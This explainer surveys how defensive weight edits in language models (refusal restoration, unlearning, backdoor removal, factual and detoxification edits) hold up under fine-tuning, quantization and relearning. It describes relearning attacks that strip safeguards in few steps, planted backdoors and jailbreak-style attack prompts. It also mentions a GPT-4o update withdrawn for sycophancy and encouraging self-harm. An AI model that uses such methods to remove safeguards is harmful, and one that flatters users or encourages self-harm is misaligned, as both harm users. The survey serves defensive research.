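# How well defensive weight edits last in language models

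## What a defensive weight edit is and what can undo it

A defensive weight edit is a targeted change to the numbers inside a trained language model, meant to add or restore safe behavior. Developers use these edits to make a model refuse harmful requests, remove hazardous knowledge, or stop it from obeying a hidden trigger. The model usually changes again afterwards. Customers train it further on their own data, hobbyists compress it, attackers try to bring the old behavior back, and developers make more edits. An edit's durability is how much of its effect remains after changes like these.

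### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, usually billions of them, which training sets and which stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the intermediate results, which differ with every prompt. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector $x$, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, write this for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

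$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. Each block ends in a matrix, $W_O$ for attention and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the MLP, whose output is added to the running vector. These matrices are natural places for an edit because every later layer works on what they add.

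The MLP also behaves somewhat like a lookup table, as *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed. Its first matrix compares the input with a set of patterns, the keys, and $W_{\text{out}}$ adds a stored vector, the value, for each pattern that matches. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this picture to rewrite single facts, so that a model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their edit and the refusal edit of Abu Shairah and colleagues have the same simple form:

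$$W' = W + u v^{\top}.$$

For any input $z$, the new matrix returns the old output $Wz$ plus a multiple of $u$, whose size depends on how well $z$ matches $v$. In the factual edit, $v$ matches the subject of one fact. In the refusal edit, $u$ is the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ. There, $v$ is an average of the matrix's own rows, so the edit shifts the output for a typical input slightly toward refusal.

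### Three uses, and a blurred border with training

Some defensive edits restore refusal. People publish "uncensored" models that they have trained not to refuse. Abu Shairah and colleagues put the refusals back without any training, using a direction that they compute from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

Other edits, called unlearning, aim to remove hazardous knowledge, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still gets nothing useful. Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the content to remove, and usually a retain set, on which the model's behavior should stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of unlearning, made up of 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge.

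The remaining use is to remove a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Many contributors often work on an open model before it reaches a user, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that any of them may plant a backdoor.

Ordinary safety training pursues safe behavior by a broader route. Developers train the model on many examples of safe answers, or on people's preferences between answers, and the training may change any of the weights. An edit has a narrower target and usually changes fewer weights or needs less data, but the difference is one of degree. Gradient difference, a common unlearning method, is plainly training: it minimizes

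$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

which drives the model's error up on the forget set and down on the retain set, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, is a training run too, though a confined one. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) lists settings in which RMU fine-tunes just three layers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, get their safety "patch" by subtraction: they train the model, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add a thinned-out part of the difference back to the original. By that route any training run yields a patch.

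Ordinary training doesn't always change every weight either. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 70% of the weights stayed unchanged throughout one kind of reinforcement learning, while supervised training changed a much larger share. Asking what each method changed, and by how much, is therefore safer than asking whether it counts as an edit.

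### Four later changes, and who makes them

Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data by someone with no wish to weaken safety, such as a firm that wants better answers in its own field. Often the firm uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The effect on safety varies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes through the data and rarer after that. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics ended up safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. These models had ordinary safety training and no defensive edit. Direct evidence about how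 edits survive fine-tuning comes mostly from factual edits, which *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found to decay substantially.

In a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model to bring back what the edit suppressed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that the forget set restores lost knowledge with the fewest examples, while retained or unrelated text works more slowly. Casper and colleagues judge that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning can undo leading safety-training and unlearning methods, and that the most resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

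Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid so that they take fewer bits to store and the model can run on cheaper hardware. The person quantizing the model may not care about the edit or know that it exists. If the edit changed a weight only slightly, rounding can give that weight the same value it would have had without the edit.

A model's maintainers also make further edits as facts go out of date and new deletion requests arrive. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They applied each pair in both orders. When they used RMU for unlearning, switching the order of unlearning and fact editing changed accuracy on hazardous questions by at most 4 percentage points. The change was 24 points when they used gradient difference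 for unlearning and LoRA for fact editing. Whether a model can retain the effects of both edits therefore depends heavily on the methods.

Pruning, model merging and distillation can also impair safety. Toolkits such as TamperBench test models against a range of tampering methods, but Casper and colleagues note that research on resistance to tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning.

### Keeping the weights or publishing them

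A provider that keeps its weights and sells access to the model controls every later change. It can test again after each edit, quantize before the final test, and withdraw a version that fails. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update was sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. Outsiders can alter such a model only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider offers one, and the provider can still make the last change. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result. The provider can therefore maintain a fragile edit by applying it again.

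Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, and its publisher can't be sure that a later patch will reach existing copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A downloader can also switch off any filter that came with the model, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights, where the downloader can remove it with further training. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and think the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

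### Measuring what comes back

Durability takes at least three measurements: before the edit, after it, and after the later change. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answers 65% of hazardous four-choice questions correctly before unlearning, 27% after it and 58% after relearning. Pure guessing would give 25%. The share of the original accuracy that returned is

$$\frac{58}{65} \approx 89\%.$$

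The share of the lost accuracy that the model regained is

$$\frac{58 - 27}{65 - 27} = \frac{31}{38} \approx 82\%.$$

The two differ because the first gives credit for accuracy that never went away. The unlearned model already stood at 27/65, or 42% of the original, before anyone tried to relearn anything. The second measure starts from zero. The gap is widest when little comes back:

| Accuracy after relearning | Share of original accuracy | Share of lost accuracy regained |
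|---|---|---|
| 27% (no recovery) | 42% | 0% |
| 40% | 62% | 34% |
| 58% | 89% | 82% |
| 65% (full recovery) | 100% | 100% |

"62% recovered" in one study and "34% recovered" in another may be the same result. Durability, as defined above, is 100% minus the figure in the right-hand column, so about 18% of the edit's effect survived in the invented example. One can also subtract chance from both parts of the first ratio, which gives (58 − 25)/(65 − 25), or about 83%. This is close to the second measure because unlearning had reduced the model almost to guessing. The same arithmetic works for refusal edits and backdoors with attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted behavior, except that the edit may have been only partly effective at the start.

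Relearning can also teach. If the attacker trains on the very questions in the test, a high score afterwards shows nothing about what was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, deal with this by splitting the forgotten facts into independent groups, retraining on some and testing on the rest. They then divide by a control, the original model after the same retraining:

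$$\text{Recovery Rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

If the original model in the invented example rose from 65% to 68% under that retraining, the rate would be 58/68, or 85%. Deeb and Roger checked their method with invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen them scored no higher than 31.2% on the held-out ones. Small tests are noisy, and with 157 held-out questions and two runs, they put the uncertainty at up to about 5.5 points either way. In the example, an error of that size in the final score would shift the share regained by some 14 points, and a score of 27% would be indistinguishable from guessing.

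All of these measure behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) treats the survival of the changed weights as a separate question. Later training can restore the old behavior without reversing the edit.

### Why a broken model can look safe

A recovery score alone can make a broken model look like a lasting success, because a model that has stopped working gives no dangerous help. Xu and colleagues ran 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, by raising its error on the forget sets. At a high learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0, and relearning raised it to only 2.1%. By the arithmetic above, the edit was about 97% durable. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 0, and recovered to only 1.8%. At a lower learning rate, forget and retain accuracy fell nearly as far, to 9.1% and 6.2%, but relearning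 restored them to 80.0% and 65.0%. A collapse in accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Milder damage is harder to spot. Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning by gradient ascent (which increases the error in the same way, but without a retain set) on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Average attack success fell from 24% to 12.25%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, rose from 8% to 35.2%, and the model's conversation score dropped from 6.01 to 4.01 out of 10. Some of the drop in attack success may only reflect a worse model refusing more often. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) counts repetitive answers as well as unsafe ones, which is sensible because a reply that loops on one phrase is harmless but useless.

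Automatic judges can also flag harmless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, and one of them began answering safety questions with single letters. The judge, another language model, flagged many of those letters as unsafe. The researchers recommend always measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

Deeb and Roger check capability in their main comparison by including only unlearning runs that lost at most 5% of the original accuracy on the retain set. But a check of general ability cannot replace a test of the edit itself. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that, for one pairing of a fact editor with a pruning method, the order in which the two were applied made no measurable difference to scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but changed the success of the edits by 24 points.

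## Why edited facts fade when the model is fine-tuned

Researchers have measured durability most systematically on edits that change single facts. These edits have much the same algebra as the refusal edit above, though they aren't safety measures, and they are easy to score because the model either gives the new answer or doesn't. Many fade under fine-tuning, and how many depends heavily on the model, the editing method and the kind of training.

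### How ROME writes one fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) is the method that changed the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to Paris. To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, then restored activations one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. ROME edits $W_{\text{out}}$ (from here on, $W$) in one of these MLPs.

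Before changing any weights, ROME computes two vectors. The key $k_*$ is the input to $W$ at the subject's last token, averaged over a set of short random texts placed before the subject. The value $v_*$ is an output of $W$ that would make the model produce "Paris". ROME finds $v_*$ by adjusting the MLP's output at that token, while penalizing changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

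The rest is least squares. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use, $V$ their values, and $C = KK^{\top}$. If $W$ fits the old pairs as well as possible, then $WC = VK^{\top}$. ROME looks for the matrix that fits the old pairs best while returning the new value exactly:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a vector that enforces the constraint, turns this into

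$$\hat W C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top} = WC + \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$, and then using the constraint to find $\Lambda$, gives

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The numerator is the difference between ROME's target value and the value the old matrix returns. $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, and its inverse reduces the edit along heavily used directions.

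A two-by-two case shows this (the numbers are invented). Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The old matrix returns $(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is $1.25$, $\Lambda = (0, 1.6)$ and

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

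The new matrix returns $(1,3)$ for the edited key, as required. As a small side effect, it returns $(1, 0.4)$ instead of $(1,0)$ for the common input $(1,0)$, an error of 0.4. Without $C$, the error would have been 1.

### What a later weight change does to the fact

Now suppose that fine-tuning adds a further change $D$ to the edited matrix. The recalled value becomes

$$(\hat W + D)k_* = v_* + Dk_*.$$

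The value returned for the fact therefore changes by $Dk_*$, which is $D$ times the fact's key. If $D$ subtracts 1 from the bottom-right entry of the example, the matrix returns $(1,2)$, halfway back to the old value, even though $D$ is not the edit in reverse. A change that adds 1 to the bottom-left entry and subtracts 1 from the bottom-right is larger, but it leaves the fact intact because $Dk_* = 0$. The size of the weight change alone is therefore a poor guide to what happens to an edit.

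Fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, and then the key itself arrives altered, as $k_* + \delta$. The output is

$$(\hat W + D)(k_*+\delta) = v_* + Dk_* + (\hat W + D)\delta,$$

so a fact can fade even if nobody touches the matrix that holds it. Later layers can also change what they do with the recalled value.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together and spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, it edits layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the activation layer 8 would need to produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains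 that MEMIT also relaxes ROME's exact constraint, so the new facts only have to fit well on average, alongside the old ones. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, 96.7% of the new facts were the model's top answer, against 21.0% when ROME made the edits one by one.

AlphaEdit adds a stricter protection for old knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, encode 100,000 Wikipedia facts as a matrix of keys, $K_0$, and look for its null space, the directions in which those keys have no component. If $P$ projects onto that space, then $PK_0 = 0$, and an edit of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the old facts alone:

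$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

In the two-by-two example, suppose all the old keys lie along $(1,0)$. Ignoring a stabilizing term, AlphaEdit would change only the bottom-right entry, from 1 to 3. The edited key again returns $(1,3)$, and $(1,0)$ now returns exactly what it did before the edit. In a real model hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues allow edits along directions where a measure of use (the eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$) is below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

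The two updates are close relatives. Write $K_1$ for the keys of the new facts, $R$ for the gap between their desired and current values, and $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^{\top}\left(K_pK_p^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}+K_0K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1}.$$

Both protect existing knowledge from the new edit. Neither has a term that protects the edit from later training.

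Further editing also eventually does damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models lose earlier edits as new ones are added, though ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits, but found that performance declined after about 5,000. They also found that large numbers of factual edits weakened refusal behavior on XSTest, so a maintainer updating facts can accidentally weaken a safeguard.

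### How many edits survive fine-tuning

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, with more than 200 configurations, in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then trained the model on 170,000 commonsense-reasoning questions. They used full fine-tuning (which can change every weight), LoRA, or DoRA (a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately).

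The edits came from two collections, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact contains false facts, and an edit succeeds if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. zsRE contains true facts, and an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top choice. An unedited model already answers some zsRE questions correctly, so it scores above zero.

The paper's text and tables disagree in places. The text gives a fall from 93% to 50% as the largest, but the tables contain one from 100% to 19%, for 100 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-2 XL after full fine-tuning. Some of the average declines don't follow from the success rates either. The raw success rates are the safer guide, and the comparisons below use them. These are the rates for 1,000 zsRE edits, with the unedited models for reference:

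| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.5% | 23.4% | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 32.8% | 32.7% | 32.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
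| Llama 2, unedited | 45.6% | 46.9% | 42.3% | – |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

The blank stands for a figure that duplicates GPT-J's on all three of the paper's measures, probably a copying error.

After LoRA fine-tuning, Llama 2 still gave about half of the answers edited in with AlphaEdit, but an unedited Llama 2 scored 46.9% after the same training. If the two scores cover the same questions, the edit's advantage over the unedited model shrank from 47.6 percentage points to 3.5, leaving only about 7% of its effect. By the same calculation, about 81% of the effect remained in GPT-J.

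Full fine-tuning produced the sharpest contrast between models. In GPT-J, nearly all the edits survived, and even with 10,000 edits MEMIT's success rate fell only from 96.6% to 89.4%. In Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, most edits failed afterwards. Across the six edited cases, success rates fell by an average of 29 points after full fine-tuning and about 25 after either LoRA or DoRA. The average for full fine-tuning isn't representative of any single case, because three barely changed or improved and the other three fell by between 41 and 69 points.

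GPT-J's edits may have survived full fine-tuning partly because that training changed the model so little, so their survival doesn't show that GPT-J holds edits better. On the eight tasks that the training was meant to teach, an unedited GPT-J averaged 37% after full fine-tuning and 64% after LoRA. In Llama 2, by contrast, full fine-tuning seems to have damaged recall of facts in general. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact and full fine-tuning, it chose the edited answer 48.6% of the time. On neighboring facts that nobody had edited, it chose the correct answer 52.1% of the time, down from 84.0%. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Cheng and colleagues think general forgetting is an unlikely cause because the fine-tuned models do well on the eight tasks, but the models had just been trained on those tasks.

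### Counting edits that flip

A success rate can hide turnover. If 100 of 1,000 edits stop working and 60 that had failed begin to work, the rate falls by only 4 points. Cheng and colleagues therefore define an Edit Flip Ratio:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed after it}}{\text{all edits}}.$$

In this example the ratio is 10%. The paper's text describes the denominator as only the successful edits, which would make the ratio higher whenever some edits fail at the start.

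Measuring how many edits flip from success to failure is a good idea, but the published values are hard to use. LoRA fine-tuning lowered GPT-J's success rate on 1,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact from 100% to 99%. That means exactly 1% of the edits flipped, but the paper gives 8.12%. The figures must come from different tests, or at least one is wrong.

In individual cases, edits tended to last when the new answer was a common word such as "English" or "piano", and to disappear when it was a rarer word such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi). Losing an edit didn't always bring the old answer back. For example, one edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London.

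The share of edits that survived was up to 14 points lower when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on factual knowledge, than when they fine-tuned on the commonsense questions. They caution that poorly chosen training settings could explain the difference.

### Is the null space to blame?

AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's after fine-tuning. The clearest comparison is Llama 2 with 1,000 CounterFact edits, because both editors started near 100%. After LoRA, MEMIT's success rate was 94.0% and AlphaEdit's was 52.4%. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results, since its summary repeats MEMIT's zsRE figures in the CounterFact row.) In the same test on GPT-2 XL, however, MEMIT lost more, falling from 93.4% to 78.4% while AlphaEdit fell from 100% to 89.3%.

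One possible reason is that the null-space constraint makes the edits fragile. The experiments don't test this hypothesis, but the algebra suggests how it could work. AlphaEdit can use only the part of a key that lies in little-used directions. Suppose that part has size 0.1 and the edit has to add 2 to the output. The edit must then multiply that part by 20, so if fine-tuning in earlier layers shrinks that part by 0.05, the edit loses half its effect. An edit that also used the larger part of the key would be less sensitive to such a shift. Testing this would require measuring how far the keys move, separately from changes to the edited matrix.

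Cheng and colleagues suggest that, with both editors, edits are incomplete and easy to disrupt because they change only a few layers, while the model spreads each fact over many. They also measured how editing and fine-tuning each changed the model's activations. Edits moved the activations slightly, mainly from the edited layers onward, while fine-tuning moved them much further and nearly at right angles to the edit. The researchers see this as part of the reason edits get overwritten. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and a perpendicular change doesn't cancel the edit. It could still override the edit by making other answers more likely.

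### Original facts hold up better

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning erodes all facts alike by tracking 50 edited facts and 100 original ones through the same training. They picked only facts that the model had known with some confidence, where the right answer led the runner-up by at least 10 percentage points. They also removed training texts that shared keywords with the facts, so that the training wouldn't directly contradict the edits.

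GPT-2 XL went through four kinds of fine-tuning: 60,000 samples of web text, 3,000 short factual statements, 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 10,000 instructions with answers. Training on each task stopped at a fixed level of performance, so that every edited model learned roughly the same amount.

The original facts dropped from 100% to about 80% when the model was edited, and fine-tuning barely lowered them further in any of the four cases. The edited facts started at 100% and generally ended lower than the original ones, though how much they fell depended heavily on the editor. ROME and MEMIT did worst on web text, reviews and instructions. On the short factual statements, which have the same format as the edits, ROME did best. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the format in which it was written.

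Llama 3 8B, a newer model that they trained only on instructions, gave these results:

| Editor | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN trains a second network to compute the weight changes. With 50 edited facts, ROME's sampling error is around 13 points either way, far less than the gap between ROME and MALMEN, so edits don't inevitably fade. However, MALMEN edited the last six of the model's 32 layers while ROME edited layer 6, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layers edited. MALMEN's edited facts also fell from 100%, and matched the original facts only at the end.

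Wen and Zhang tracked an edit that changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit, but it fell to 29.7% less than halfway through the first pass over the web text. After two passes, the top answer was Intel, at 24.7%, and Microsoft wasn't among the top three. As with Laurent Cars, the edit faded without the old fact returning. They found the same across their edits, and another word of the same kind usually replaced the edited answer.

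Their explanation is that pretraining presents a fact in many phrasings and probably stores it across many layers, while an edit writes it in one phrasing and a few places. This fits the results, but they didn't test it, for example by writing the same edit from many phrasings.

### Freezing the edited layers

If edited facts fade because fine-tuning changes the edited matrix, freezing that matrix should help them last. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, by editing layer 1 and then fine-tuning only the layers above a cut-off. More edited facts survived as the cut-off rose, and when only the layers after 40 could change, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. In the equation above, both $D$ and $\delta$ are then zero.

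A second experiment tested edits to layer 10 by fine-tuning only a window of five layers. Edited facts were retained least when the window was centered on layer 10. Original facts lasted about equally well wherever the window was, which fits the idea that they are less localized than edited ones.

Cheng and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion: freezing the edited layers gave no benefit, and training everything preserved more edits. Their comparison has a flaw, though. The scores that they give for Llama 2 before fine-tuning and with all layers trained match, to the last digit, scores that they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Llama 2's own results with AlphaEdit on CounterFact support a different reading:

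| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.1% |
| All, with LoRA | 66% | 52.4% |
| All, with DoRA | 61% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66% | 57.8% |
| All except the edited layers | 72% | 60.3% |

On these figures, freezing the edited layers saved between 3 and 11 points, a small gain. Going by the algebra, it may have been smaller than Wen and Zhang's because AlphaEdit had changed layers 4 to 8, and fine-tuning could still alter the keys by changing the layers below. Freezing every layer up to and including the edited ones should protect the edit better than freezing the edited layers alone.

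The protection makes fine-tuning harder. Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data when fewer layers could learn, and they point out that a model with edits in every layer would have no layers left to train. Someone who controls the final model can avoid these problems by reapplying the edit after fine-tuning.

### What carries over to safety edits

The same algebra applies to any edit that adds a fixed change to a matrix. If fine-tuning adds $D$ to a matrix with a refusal edit, $W + uv^{\top}$, the matrix's output shifts by $D$ times its input. The edit's effect also depends on the input the matrix receives from earlier layers. The advice to retest an edit after fine-tuning, and to compare it with an unedited model that has had the same training, also applies to refusal edits.

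The survival rates of factual edits don't carry over to refusal edits. A factual edit relies on one narrow key, and a small shift can make another word more likely. A refusal edit has to work on many kinds of harmful prompts, so the same training might weaken it on some and leave it intact on others. Even DINM, an editor that suppresses harmful answers by changing part of one layer, has a broader target than a single fact. Most of the tested factual edits also insert false facts, which contradict what the model learned in pretraining, whereas a refusal edit may restore something the model had learned before. But the true facts in zsRE faded as well, so falsehood can't fully explain the fading.

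The models tested are also not typical of current ones. Cheng and colleagues rely mostly on models released between 2019 and 2023. When they tried a 2025 DeepSeek model, the edits worked so poorly that fine-tuning had little to erase. Suresh and Hariharan likewise found that AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.

The stability of original facts is also no evidence that ordinary safety training is equally stable, because models learn those facts in pretraining, while safety training comes later and uses far less data. Neither study compared a safety edit with safety training.

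## Edits that suppress harmful answers

ROME and MEMIT need a subject such as "Space Needle" to find where to edit. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Detoxification* that harmful requests often have no such subject, so a safety edit needs another way to choose which weights to change. DINM (detoxifying with intraoperative neural monitoring), a 2024 method, chooses them by comparing a harmful answer with a safe one. It needs only one example and a few training steps.

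### How DINM chooses and changes a layer

The example consists of an attack prompt $X$, an unsafe answer to it and a safe answer. DINM runs the model on the attack followed by each answer in turn and records the activations $h_l$ at every layer $l$. It then picks the layer where the two sets of activations are farthest apart:

$$l^* = \arg\max_l\ \|h_l^{\text{safe}} - h_l^{\text{unsafe}}\|.$$

In an invented example, the activations at layer 1 are $(1,2)$ for the safe answer and $(1,3)$ for the unsafe one, a distance of 1. At layer 2 they are $(4,0)$ and $(1,4)$, a distance of 5, so DINM edits layer 2.

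In that layer it trains only $W_{\text{out}}$, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. Writing $W$ for the old matrix and $W'$ for the new one, it minimizes

$$-c\,\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,P_{W}(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The second (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predictions on a harmless text $q$ have moved from the original ones, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. ROME computes its edit with a formula, but DINM uses gradient steps, so the strength of its edit depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, which scales each step.

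A large gap between activations shows where the model represents the two answers differently, but the harmful answer may originate elsewhere. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, and the formula doesn't correct for this, so it may favor later layers. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) object in *DELMAN* that choosing a whole layer is imprecise and can damage the model's general performance.

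Two simpler editors, FT-L and FT-M, often serve as comparisons. FT-L fine-tunes one MLP layer without looking for a harmful layer. FT-M is a variant that *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits to a suggestion by Damien de Mijolla. According to *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), FT-L focuses on predicting the last token, while FT-M trains on the target answer and masks the original text.

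### What SafeEdit measures

DINM's developers also built SafeEdit, a benchmark that covers nine categories of unsafe content. Each test case combines a harmful question with an attack prompt, text designed to get the model to answer it. Defense success is the share of these cases that the edited model answers safely, as judged by a classifier. Defense generalization applies the same test to four variations: the question alone, the question with a different attack, the attack with a different question, and a different question with a different attack.

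An edit can score well on defense success and badly on generalization. When Lu and colleagues applied FT-L to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, defense success rose from 8.4% to 81.6%, but average generalization fell from 20.6% to 19.8%. The edit taught the model to handle particular attacks, but when harmful questions were asked without an attack prompt, safe answers fell from 38.9% to 12.2%.

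The original 2024 study compared DINM with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), the study concluded that those two methods may only suppress the activation of harmful parameters, while DINM reduces the harmfulness of the parameters themselves. This claim about how the methods work inside the model didn't come from training the models again to see which safeguard lasted. The study also reported that one edit could protect against other attacks, but it didn't check whether the "safe" answers made sense.

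### When a safe answer is only repetition

Dong, Tang and colleagues made that check in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, testing DINM and FT-M on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a model asked how to hack a cash machine just repeats the word "Car". A safety classifier passes such an answer because it contains nothing harmful. The researchers call this pseudo-detoxification, meaning that the model seems safer only because it has lost the ability to answer.

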